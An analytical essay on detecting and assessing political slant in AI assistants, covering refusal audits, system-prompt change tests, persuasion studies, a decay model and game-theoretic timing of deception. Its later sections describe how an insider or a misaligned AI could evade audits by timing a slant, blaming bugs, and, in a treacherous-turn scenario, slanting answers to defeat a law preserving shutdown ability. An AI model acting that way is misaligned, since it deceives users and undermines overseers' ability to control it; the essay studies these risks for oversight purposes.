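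Every two weeks, the system asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat the pages and recorded how often they refused. Overall refusal rates were low, ranging from 1.2 per cent for GPT-5 to 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1. But on the topics censored in China, DeepSeek refused about 31 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent. Its refusal rates on related topics stayed fairly stable, and refusals by GPT-5 didn't rise. An average over all 421 topics would have hidden the increase. But there were at most about ten pages on the topic, so a handful of pages account for the change. OpenAI hadn't announced a change of policy, and the timing alone doesn't show that the war in Gaza caused the increase.

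GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion also increased, reaching 30 per cent in September, shortly after GPT-5 began refusing pages on the subject. To investigate, Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 several pages 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. One request per page can evidently give the wrong impression, so it is worth repeating the test after an alarm.

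AI Watchman measures refusals, which are only one form a slant can take. A model might repeat a Wikipedia page perfectly and still give a one-sided answer about the same subject. Many refusals also had no obvious political content. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in about 70 per cent of its refusals, although it repeated many longer pages.

The system's way of recognising refusals can also become outdated. The researchers compiled lists of typical refusal phrases from each model's first round of answers, so a later version that refused in different words could seem to refuse less. The count also leaves out answers that appear to comply but omit or replace part of the text. Dai and colleagues found such answers increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5. Because the researchers keep the answers, they can correct the count afterwards.

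Metaxa and Engler want to extend this approach to a much wider range of political questions, asked daily or weekly across providers, countries and languages, though they acknowledge that this would be expensive and complicated. They argue that independent researchers should collect the data themselves, because social media companies have repeatedly changed the rules for accessing their data.

### A test for hidden instructions

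Kröger and Barkett offer a cheaper way to detect changes to a system prompt. They ask the same questions several times, store the answers and ask again later. Like Cen and colleagues, they turn the answers into embeddings, then average each batch and measure how similar the two averages are.

To check whether chance could explain the difference, the program repeatedly mixes the old and new answers to each question and splits them at random into two new batches. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits produce batches as different as the real ones, the auditor concludes that something has changed. The method comes from Levin and colleagues, who earlier used it to test whether a service was running on a particular system prompt.

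Kröger and Barkett tried the test on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4, with prompts that gave the models religious views or a belief in a conspiracy theory. They also tested Grok 4 with its published prompt and a version rewritten to favour a conservative Christian worldview. Across all the experiments, the test missed 10 of 454 changed prompts and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons where the prompt had stayed the same. The test worked even when the prompt told the model to hide its belief and the questions didn't mention the conspiracy theory.

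These results show that outsiders can detect a sudden change that users might well miss. They are weaker evidence about drift, because each experiment made a single change to an otherwise unchanged model. Kröger and Barkett leave repeated testing to future work. An auditor could use the first batch as a fixed baseline, but every new model would probably trigger an alarm, whether or not its politics had changed.

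The test is so sensitive that even a typo in the system prompt can set it off, and it doesn't show the direction of a change. With a new ChatGPT release every four weeks or so, auditors might soon start ignoring the alarms. They could use the test to decide when to score the stored answers for slant.

### Developers' tests and published prompts

A developer could run a better frozen-baseline comparison than anyone outside the company. Developers know when a release is coming and can test it before users receive it. They can also keep the weights of every earlier model, which lets them test a new question on a version from two years ago.

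Some developers already test for political bias. OpenAI uses its set of about 500 questions, and Metaxa and Engler note that Anthropic has released its automated test of even-handedness for others to use. But OpenAI's published score ignores the direction of bias, so an assistant could move from a mild left-wing slant to an equally mild right-wing one and get the same score before and after. OpenAI could solve this by reporting left- and right-wing bias separately for every release.

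A company's own tests offer little protection if the company itself is slanting the assistant. It can choose the questions, change the grader or not publish an unfavourable result. Internal tests are more useful against an insider or a misaligned AI, provided the insider or AI can't also change the tests.

Anyone can run a simpler check by comparing a newly published system prompt with the old one. A single added sentence is visible even if its effect on the answers would be too small to measure, so the comparison can expose the first step of a slow drift. But it can't detect changes to weights, routing or retrieval. Claude Opus 5's judgements changed for several days in September 2026 while its published prompt stayed the same.

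Metaxa and Engler say companies disclose prompt changes inconsistently. Readers also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. The test by Levin and colleagues could help auditors check this. If an auditor can run the same model through an API with the published prompt, she can compare its answers with those from the public app. A clear difference would show that something other than the published prompt was affecting the app's answers, though not whether the effect was political.

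## Which shifts opinion more, a short strong slant or a long mild one?

A mild slant that lasts for months can shift opinion more than a strong one that lasts three days, if mildly slanted answers persuade people at all and the effect takes weeks rather than days to fade. No published experiment seems to have compared the two directly. Researchers have measured how far one conversation moves people's opinions and how much of that change lasts, and economists have estimated how years of slanted television affect votes. A simple model can combine these findings, but some of its numbers have to be invented.

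### What one persuasive conversation can do

The largest experiments used AI that researchers had instructed to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in Science), 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group did.

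Providing facts and evidence was the most effective persuasion strategy. Models told to provide information moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which implies that the message moved people by about 7 points. Asking one question and reading one answer is closer to reading the message than to having the conversation.

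Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found that models arguing for one of the two leading candidates affected voting intentions in three countries. In the American experiment, with more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The share of participants who said they would vote for her rose by 2.1 percentage points. In Canada, a model arguing for Pierre Poilievre raised his share by 7.2 points when it could use facts, but by only 2.5 when it was told to avoid them.

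AI now persuades better than professional persuaders, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with crowd workers, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. In the experiments with debaters and crowd workers, AI moved opinions by about 14 points. The debaters moved them by 8.3, even though they had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

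These figures probably overstate what a slanted assistant would do in everyday use. The models argued for one side throughout, and the participants were paid to take part. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a housing question may read two paragraphs and leave, rather than argue about rent control for 14 minutes. However, participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This might have made them more resistant, in which case the figures could understate the effect.

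### When people only asked for help

A few experiments come closer to ordinary use. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave each of 299 American Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without telling them that it might be biased. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They submitted an initial split, discussed it with the model and then made their final choice.

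Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Participants who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as the others. However, 48 per cent had asked the model what it thought of the budget, so many had invited its opinion, though not a partisan one.

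In the other task, which was closer to looking something up, participants questioned the model about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most began by asking what the topic was. The biased versions usually moved opinions in the direction of their bias. But on topics that liberals tend to support, the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one, which also moved supporters of both parties to the left. Slant may therefore add little when the facts already favor the same side.

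The experiment tested a strong slant in a single session, so it doesn't show what a mild slant does. On the Political Compass, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76 per cent of the statements, while the conservative version declined on 6 per cent and the liberal version on none. The researchers also told the biased versions which side to take on the specific topics.

Writing aids can influence people less openly. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Their posts leaned toward that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. The study used a much older model than today's assistants use, but later work supports its finding. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants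 Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people and found that biased autocomplete suggestions again shifted attitudes toward the AI's position.

Most participants in the later experiments didn't see the suggestions as biased or notice that their own views had moved. Scientific American quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that warnings before and after the task made no difference. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning did help, but in those experiments people spent at least three exchanges with a model that argued with them. A warning may be more useful against an argument than against a few words suggested while someone is writing.

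The best evidence on mild slant comes from chatbot answers that weren't designed to persuade. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) reports that the summaries popular chatbots give when asked simple history questions can influence readers' social and political opinions. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, describes the shifts as subtle and says they occurred even when the information was accurate and the question neutral. A slant in emphasis can therefore have some effect, but these findings don't show that the effect is proportional to the size of the slant.

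### How much remains later

Opinions measured as soon as a conversation ends are a poor guide to the lasting effect of a short slant. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of their 2025 participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the election experiments, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

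The 2026 study followed people for much longer. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The team had not preregistered this follow-up. In a separate experiment on donations to Save the Children, neither AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

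*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a small study, found that a chatbot's effect on moral judgements did not fade over two weeks. Participants discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to make their judgements stricter or more lenient. The abstract describes the effect as growing stronger with time, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken just after the conversation.

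Among the 47 people who returned, ratings of the scenarios where the chatbot encouraged leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 on a nine-point scale, and then to 6.81. Ratings in the control condition also fell, from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38. Subtracting the control change leaves an effect of 0.47 points both times. The effect was surprisingly durable, but with so few people, the true effect could easily have shrunk or grown between the two measurements.

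| Experiment | Effect at first | Time until follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues, lenient direction | 0.47 on a nine-point scale | About two weeks | About 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o | Roughly 10 points out of 100 | One month | 36–42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI persuaders | 12.9 points out of 100 | Median of ten months | About 14% |

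Persistence is often easier to picture as a half-life, the time it takes for half of an effect to disappear. If an effect has half-life *h*, the share left after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/*h*). The one-month results imply a half-life of about 20 to 24 days. At that rate, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but the 1.9 points that remained in the later study imply a half-life of about 110 days.

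The two studies used different models, which may explain part of the gap. But a simple explanation is that most of a change in opinion fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer. The lasting part would matter a great deal to someone who could add to it every day.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that exposed people to a slanted assistant repeatedly over several weeks and tracked their political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans* calls for tests of whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. That supports the idea that the effects of exposure can accumulate, but judging what an image shows is very different from forming an opinion about immigration over several months.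 Repetition could also weaken the effect if users grew tired of an assistant's views and began to discount them.

### Years of slanted television

The best substitute evidence on long exposure comes from cable television. Fisher and colleagues cite research by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan as evidence that long contact with biased media influences people's decisions. *The Fox News Effect* (2007) examines the conservative channel Fox News, which launched in October 1996. By November 2000, cable companies in about 20 per cent of American towns offered it.

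DellaVigna and Kaplan compared towns with and without Fox rather than viewers and non-viewers, since conservatives are more likely to watch the channel in the first place. After they allowed for differences in population and local cable systems, whether a town had Fox by 2000 seemed largely due to chance. Across 9,256 towns, Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 in those with Fox than in those without. Only some residents watched it, so this implies that the channel persuaded between 3 and 28 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how one counts the audience.

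In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu used channel numbers to estimate how watching Fox News affects voting. People tend to watch a channel more if it has a low number, and Fox's number varied from place to place for reasons that had little to do with local politics. Where its number led people to watch an extra 2.5 minutes a week, or about two hours a year, the Republican vote share among them was 0.3 points higher.

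Martin and Yurukoglu also modeled how viewers choose channels and how those channels then change the viewers' politics. From this model, they estimated that without Fox, the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The larger effect in 2008 could mean that the slant's influence accumulated, but the audience also grew over those years and the channel became more conservative. Because viewers kept watching up to each election, the figures don't separate the influence of old broadcasts from that of recent ones.

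The television evidence does at least show that small amounts of slanted content can affect votes when people keep receiving them. Newspapers provide similar evidence. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof's study of tabloid campaigns and Euroscepticism in England among the research that supports long-term influence on attitudes and behaviour. But in each case the content was openly partisan. Two and a half minutes of Fox is a small amount of strongly slanted content, much like one very biased answer a month from an assistant, so it is weak evidence about an assistant whose every answer is slightly slanted.

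### A model of build-up and decay

Suppose that a slanted assistant moves average opinion a little each day, while some of the earlier movement fades. Let *O* be the shift in opinion, in points on a 100-point scale, and let *s* be the strength of the slant, from 0 for none to 1 for the full slant. Then

d*O*/d*t* = β*s* − λ*O*

where β is the daily effect of a full slant and λ is the rate of decay. If the slant stays the same from day 0, the solution is

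*O*(*t*) = (β*s*/λ) × (1 − e^(−λ*t*)).

The numbers here are invented. Let β be 0.1 points a day, averaged over all users. That could happen if 1 per cent of them discussed the topic on any given day and each conversation moved them by 10 points, which is a high estimate for ordinary help. Let the half-life be 30 days, which makes λ 0.693/30, or about 0.023 a day. Changing β would scale every result by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which slant shifts opinion more.

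Three days at full slant move opinion by about 0.29 points. If the provider then removes the slant, 0.145 points of that shift remain after one month and about 0.07 after two. A steady slant one tenth as strong adds only 0.01 points a day, but the total shift passes 0.29 points after about 48 days. It levels off near 0.43 points, where opinion fades each day by as much as the assistant adds.

Comparing the mild slant with 0.29 somewhat understates its relative effect, because the short slant's effect fades from the third day on. The mild slant's effect exceeds what remains of the short one's after only about 23 days. Which comparison matters depends on whether the actor wants a brief peak, for instance on election day, or a lasting change.

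### What happens with faster or slower fading

With other half-lives, the mild slant may need only a month to pass the strong one's peak, or it may never do so.

| Half-life | Peak after three days at full slant | Level that a steady tenth approaches | Day on which the tenth passes the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.26 | 0.10 | Never |
| 22 days | 0.29 | 0.32 | 74 |
| 30 days | 0.29 | 0.43 | 48 |
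| 110 days | 0.30 | 1.59 | 33 |
| No fading | 0.30 | No limit | 30 |

If the half-life is shorter than about 20 days, a slant of one tenth can never build up to the peak that a full slant reaches in three days. The one-month results for GPT-4o imply a half-life of 20 to 24 days. On that evidence alone, the mild slant would barely exceed the strong slant's peak, and it would take more than two months to do so.

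A model in which 15 per cent of each shift never fades and the rest has a half-life of 17 days roughly reproduces both the one-month and ten-month results. In this model, the mild slant takes about 62 days to pass the short one's peak. After a year it has moved opinion by about 0.76 points and its effect is still growing, while the short slant's effect has fallen to 0.045 points. The longest follow-up ended at ten months, so it is unknown whether the remaining effect is permanent.

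The comparison is simpler if the shift in opinion is added up over time, so that half a point for two days counts the same as one point for one day. Each day of slant then eventually contributes β*s*/λ, so the total depends only on the slant's strength multiplied by its duration. Three days at full strength produce the same total as 30 days at a tenth, however quickly opinions fade. The exposure arithmetic for abrupt and incremental slants, including the break-even point of five and a half release intervals, therefore applies unchanged to this total.

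### If the effect isn't proportional to the slant

The model assumes that a slant one tenth as strong has one tenth of the effect. If persuasion saturates, so that most of the effect comes from the first part of the slant, the mild slant would shift opinion much more than the model predicts. For example, if a slant one tenth as strong had three tenths of the effect, the mild slant would pass the short slant's peak after 11 days instead of 48.

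There is some evidence for this kind of saturation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, the number of claims in a conversation fell by about two-thirds, but the persuasive effect fell by only about 30 per cent. However, the shorter messages were still entirely one-sided, so the slant was not milder even though there were fewer claims.

Saturation can also come from the audience, because only some users may be open to changing their minds. Once they have, more slant achieves little. Suppose the assistant can never shift average opinion by more than half a point, and each day's effect shrinks as opinion approaches that limit. Three days at full slant then produce a shift of 0.22 points. The mild slant takes about 66 days to exceed that and levels off at 0.23. The limit reduces the influence of both slants and leaves the mild one with almost no long-run advantage.

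The argument for slow drift would be weakest if mildly slanted answers had no effect at all. Readers might ignore small differences in emphasis, or their own views might outweigh them. The three-day slant would then shift opinion more, however long the mild one lasted. The Yale findings on history summaries count against this, since those answers were ordinary and accurate, but they don't rule it out for a slant only a tenth as strong as a noticeable one.

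A threshold would weaken a steadily growing slant much less. Suppose a slant rises by a tenth each month, reaching full strength in the tenth month, and its effect on opinion has a half-life of 30 days. The shift in opinion passes 0.29 points on about day 35 and reaches 3.9 points at the end of the tenth month. If only a slant of one tenth had no effect, the first month would contribute nothing, but the final shift would still be almost exactly 3.9 points because hardly any of the first month's effect would have remained by then.

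### How many people does each one reach?

An average shift of 0.29 points can come from a large change in a few people's opinions or a small change in many people's. If a random 1 per cent of users discuss the topic on any day, a strong slant lasting three days reaches about 3 per cent of users. A mild slant lasting 48 days reaches about 38 per cent, so it produces the same average with a much smaller shift per person.

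Whether a long mild slant changes more votes than a short strong one depends on how close people are to changing sides. If they are spread evenly, moving ten people by one point each changes as many votes, on average, as moving one person by ten. A mild slant would do better if many users were almost undecided. It would do worse if most were several points from the dividing line, since a one-point shift would change what they told a pollster but not how they voted. Users who ask about politics every week would also encounter a long slant many times, and the lack of experiments on repeated exposure matters most for them.

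The last premise of the case for slow drift is that it moves opinion as much as a sudden slant of the same final size. In the model, this is nearly true after ten months, when the drift has shifted opinion by 3.9 points and a sudden slant left in place would have shifted it by 4.3. But the sudden slant would have reached 3.9 points after about 100 days, so users would have spent most of the ten months with more strongly shifted opinions than under the drift. Slow drift has an advantage only if the provider withdraws the sudden slant early, and that advantage shrinks from enormous if the withdrawal comes after three days to nothing if it comes after four months.

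## When would a sudden slant still serve the actor?

A sudden slant that lasts three days has almost no effect on opinion a few months later, but that may not matter to an actor who needs opinion to move only on one particular day. Quick detection is therefore not enough to make a sudden slant self-limiting. Someone has to notice it before it does its harm, whoever controls the assistant has to remove it, and the actor has to face some consequence for being discovered, or they can try again.

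### A slant that starts just before a vote

A provider can restore an old model in about a day, but voters can't change their ballots after casting them. Under the same invented numbers as before, a full slant moves average opinion by 0.1 points a day, and the half-life is 30 days. This example also assumes that the provider needs three days to notice a slant and remove it.

If the slant starts 30 days before the vote, the provider rolls it back after three days. It shifts opinion by 0.29 points, of which 0.16 remain on voting day. Without the rollback, the shift would have reached 2.16 points by then, so the rollback prevents 93 per cent of it. If the slant starts two days before the vote, it shifts opinion by 0.20 points, and the rollback prevents none of that because it comes a day after the vote.

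The late slant has slightly more effect on the vote, even though it runs one day less. The difference depends on how fast opinions fade.

| Half-life of the effect | Left on voting day if the slant starts 30 days before | Left on voting day if it starts two days before |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 22 days | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 30 days | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 110 days | 0.25 | 0.20 |

If the persuasive effect has a half-life longer than about 47 days, more of it remains from the early slant, which ran for an extra day and has faded little. The persuasion experiments imply half-lives both above and below 47 days, so they don't settle whether an actor would gain by waiting until the last moment.

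Starting late also limits how far the actor can shift opinion. An undetected drift that rose to the same strength over ten months would shift opinion by 3.9 points by voting day, about 20 times as much as two days of full slant. The sudden slant's advantage is that it needs only two days of control over the assistant.

The calculation treats voters as equally open to persuasion throughout the campaign. But by the last two days many have made up their minds, and where early voting is common, some have already voted. The late slant could influence only people who are still undecided and ask the assistant about the election. At a half-life of 30 days, it would lose its advantage if there were a fifth fewer of these people than a month earlier. At a half-life of seven days, there would have to be 90 per cent fewer.

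Nobody seems to have published figures on how many voters consult an assistant in the final days. The number could rise then, since people who have ignored the campaign need information. But a sudden slant would probably still have a small effect. Suppose a tenth of voters are undecided, 5 per cent of those ask the assistant in the last two days, and a slanted answer makes one in 20 of them switch candidates. Among six million voters, that is 1,500 people. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 3,000 votes, or 0.05 per cent of the total. Most elections are not that close, but George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million.

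The objections are weaker when a small group makes the decision. If a parliament is about to vote on a treaty and ten members are undecided, the actor needs to reach only them and the staff who prepare their briefings. These people have a reason to ask the assistant detailed questions until the evening before the vote, but they also have other sources and may know the subject well enough to spot a one-sided answer.

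Auditors can shorten the delay just before a vote, when it matters most. If an audit like Princeton's before the 2026 midterms produced results the same day and the provider acted overnight, a slant that began two days before the vote would last about one day.

### When the owner wants the slant

A slant that has been detected gets corrected only if the person who can withdraw the release wants to, or if someone else can force them to. xAI kept adjusting Grok in the direction Musk had asked for, even though users complained. When the owner wants the slant, publicity can help correct it only by leading users to switch to rivals, employees to refuse to help or to leak information, or someone to take legal action.

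Italian television viewers switched channels when they disliked a change in the news. After the 2001 election, control of the government passed from the centre-left to the centre-right, and news on public television shifted to the right. Left-wing viewers moved from the main public channel to another that the left still controlled. Right-leaning viewers watched more public television, which was still to the left of the private channels. This switching offset a significant part of the shift in what people saw, but not all of it.

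Those viewers had alternatives, and Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso (2015) studied what happened when Italians gained many more. Between 2008 and 2012, Italy moved to digital television, which increased the number of free channels tenfold. Of 78 new channels, 58 belonged to new companies with no ties to the government or to Silvio Berlusconi, the prime minister and media owner. From October 2008 to May 2013, the old channels' average share of viewers fell from 86 to 66 per cent, while the new digital channels' share rose from 3 to 24 per cent.

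Barone and colleagues measured the effect on votes by comparing towns in western Piedmont, which switched to digital television six months before an election, with towns in the east, which switched six months after it. The switch lowered the vote share of Berlusconi's coalition by 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points, partly because some of his earlier supporters did not vote. Italians had known for years that he controlled most of the old channels. That knowledge does not seem to have cancelled the slant, because if it had, a few more channels should have made little difference.

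Viewers also left slowly. The old channels lost just under a quarter of their audience share in four and a half years, although viewers could switch by pressing a button. People watch television for football and films as well as news, and they use an assistant for spreadsheets and recipes. Someone who dislikes its answers about immigration may keep it for everything else, especially if it remembers their earlier conversations or their employer pays for it.

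Over ten releases, a slow drift produces 45 per cent less exposure than a sudden slant that stays in place. If some users left at once because of the sudden slant and nobody left during the drift, the sudden slant would still produce more exposure unless the owner lost at least 45 per cent of the audience.

The actor's influence also depends on which users leave. If those who disagree most strongly leave, the actor loses users who would have been hard to persuade. But many of those who stay may already agree with the slant, which leaves fewer people to convert. In the extreme case, the assistant becomes a partisan product with a loyal audience and little influence beyond it.

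Rivals can advertise their neutrality and publish comparisons, but an owner may also advertise the slant, as xAI did with Grok 4.20. Employees can act sooner than customers because some of them see a change before its release. They have the most influence when the change needs many people's work, such as retraining a model, and the least when one person can rewrite the system prompt. Legal action usually takes months, which is too long to stop a slant meant to influence next week's vote. If a government ordered the slant, the authorities responsible for stopping it may answer to that government.

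### Saving a lie for the right moment

Anyone who expects an actor to avoid a slant that is sure to be discovered is assuming that the actor will still need people's trust afterwards. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses when an actor benefits more from building trust and when it benefits more from exploiting it.

One of his models has an adviser and a listener who must decide whether to believe the advice. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. In each round, the adviser learns a fact and reports it truthfully or falsely. The listener acts on the report and then finds out whether it was true.

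An adviser who is a friend always tells the truth, so a single lie exposes an enemy, and the listener ignores him from then on. Each true report makes the listener more confident that the adviser is a friend and more willing to act on the next report. The enemy therefore has one effective lie, which becomes more valuable as trust grows. If the stakes vary, he does best to tell the truth while they are low and lie when they are high.

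Sobel's enemy loses by telling the truth, because every accurate report helps someone he wants to harm. Suppose ten ordinary rounds worth 1 each are followed by a final round worth *S*, and the listener believes every report until the first lie. An enemy who lies at once gains 1 in total, while one who waits loses 1 in each ordinary round and then gains *S*, so waiting is better for him only if *S* is greater than 11. The owner of an assistant has no such loss in the ordinary rounds, since fair and accurate answers attract subscribers, so waiting is better for the owner whenever *S* is greater than 1.

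People sometimes behave this way in the laboratory. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) paired participants for 20 rounds of a game like Sobel's, in which one key round carried a different weight from the rest. About a quarter of the time, hostile advisers told the truth until the key round and then lied. This strategy had a higher expected payoff than any other that participants used. Most listeners who had not yet caught a lie showed no special caution in the key round. Ettinger and Jehiel could best explain the results by assuming that three-quarters of the participants reasoned only coarsely about the other side's behavior.

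Governments face the same choice with any means of surprise they can use only once. British intelligence let German spies under its control send years of partly true reports, then used them in 1944 to mislead Germany about the Normandy landings. *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) models how long to hold back such resources, including double agents and sudden changes in routine procedures. Axelrod warned that leaders may be overconfident that they can predict an opponent just when the stakes become large, and that better observation may increase the potential for deception. Regular audits could have this effect if years of clean results persuaded everyone that an assistant was safe to rely on in an election week.

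A hostile party can also hide an ability instead of an intention. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe a spy whose target already knows the spy is an adversary. The spy leaves secret information unused for a while, so the target believes there is no leak and acts more openly. An insider who had found a way to change an assistant's routing unnoticed might similarly wait to use it until it was worth using.

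An actor who waits may lose access in the meantime. Suppose that slanting an assistant is worth 1 to the actor in an ordinary month and 10 just before an election two years away. Waiting is the better choice if the chance of losing access is below about 9 per cent a month. An owner's chance would normally be lower than that, but an employee who expects to lose his job soon would face a higher one and might act at once.

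Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, examine relationships in which the stakes rise over time. In their model, the listener may be biased, and the adviser stops sharing information once the listener reveals this. If the decisions still to come matter enough, a biased listener has a reason to behave well early on. The greater the possible conflict of interest, the smaller the first decisions and the faster the later ones grow. People who try an assistant on recipes before asking it about politics also start small. This protects them at first, but a good record on recipes is weak evidence of what the assistant's owner will do in an election.

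### When a lie could be an honest mistake

The enemy in Sobel's model can deceive only once, because the listener always learns whether a report was true and a friend is never wrong. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends his approach to advisers whose information is unreliable, such as financial gurus and company insiders. Even an honest guru sometimes makes a bad prediction, so the public can't be sure that a false prediction was a lie. A dishonest adviser can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

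A small calculation shows how much protection this gives. Suppose that honest advisers are wrong 20 per cent of the time and dishonest ones 30 per cent, because they add some lies to their mistakes. An investor who is 90 per cent sure that an adviser is honest then sees a wrong prediction. The new probability is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.86.

Three correct predictions bring the investor's confidence back to almost exactly 90 per cent. If the adviser is dishonest, that confidence declines in the long run, but it takes about 78 predictions on average to fall to 50 per cent. If honest advisers never made mistakes, one wrong prediction would reduce it to zero.

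Assistants are closer to this case than to Sobel's. They make factual errors, providers release faulty updates, and on a contested question users may never learn which answer was right. When people discover a slant, the provider can blame a bug or an employee, and outsiders usually can't check whether that is true. xAI blamed an employee in February 2025, and its explanation may have been true.

If people accept such explanations, an actor can repeat a sudden slant. Suppose an assistant is fully slanted for three days in every 30 and the provider corrects it each time. With the numbers used for the election, opinion would eventually vary between 0.31 and 0.58 points from where it started, averaging 0.43. A permanent slant one tenth as strong would have the same average effect. People would become less likely to believe the excuse if all these "mistakes" favoured the same side, so the actor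 would have to vary them or leave long gaps between them.

The uncertainty also helps a slow actor. In the economic model in *Dynamic Deception*, other players observe an informed player's actions only imperfectly, which tempts him to use up his advantage gradually. The expected time until the truth comes out completely is infinite. Noise alone therefore doesn't favour a sudden slant. A single large lie makes most sense when one moment matters far more than the others.

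Even clear exposure of the slant may hurt the actor less than it would in Sobel's model. There, the listener loses nothing by ignoring a known enemy, but users who abandon an assistant give up a useful tool. Once the provider has apologised and removed the slant, both sides would gain from carrying on as before. Because leaving for good would hurt the users themselves, their threat to do so is hard to believe unless a rival's assistant is about as good.

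Concern for reputation can also distort honest advice. In *Political Correctness*, an adviser who shares the listener's aims may not tell the truth if she fears it will make her sound biased. If she cares enough about her reputation, she conveys no information. A provider that feared accusations of partisanship might likewise make its assistant avoid accurate statements that one party dislikes. Harsh penalties for apparent slant could therefore make answers less informative even where nobody is trying to steer users.

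### The comparison with a treacherous turn

For a misaligned AI, the closest idea to a sudden slant is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". The AI cooperates while it is weak, and increasingly so as it becomes more intelligent. Once it is strong enough, it pursues its own aims without warning. Its developers may have tested it carefully in a closed environment and found nothing wrong, because behaving well was the best strategy for a weak AI whatever its aims.

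Like Sobel's enemy, a misaligned assistant could give balanced answers for years and then slant them before one important decision. Its good record would reveal little about its aims, so neither auditors nor users would have any warning.

But the AI in Bostrom's account waits until it no longer needs anyone's trust. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that the AI turns when it can take what it wants by force and resist attempts to shut it down. An assistant that slants its answers still needs trust when the slant begins, because it has an effect only if people believe it. Its influence on each person is also small, and its developers can still switch it off, so it can succeed only if people make their decision before the slant is corrected.

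A sudden slant could still serve a misaligned AI if the decision it influences is about control of the AI itself. Suppose a legislature is about to vote on whether developers must keep the ability to shut their systems down, and a misaligned assistant helps defeat the proposal. The developers could still remove the slant the next day, but the AI would have made a later loss of control somewhat more likely using only persuasion.

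### When a sudden slant does limit itself

A sudden slant has a limited effect if the provider removes it before people make a decision they can't revisit. A three-day delay in removing it is short enough for most of the year but too long in the last days of a campaign. A provider worried about insiders could stop changing its assistant during those days and compare its answers with stored ones every morning. These precautions would leave little room for a sudden slant unless the provider's owner wanted one.

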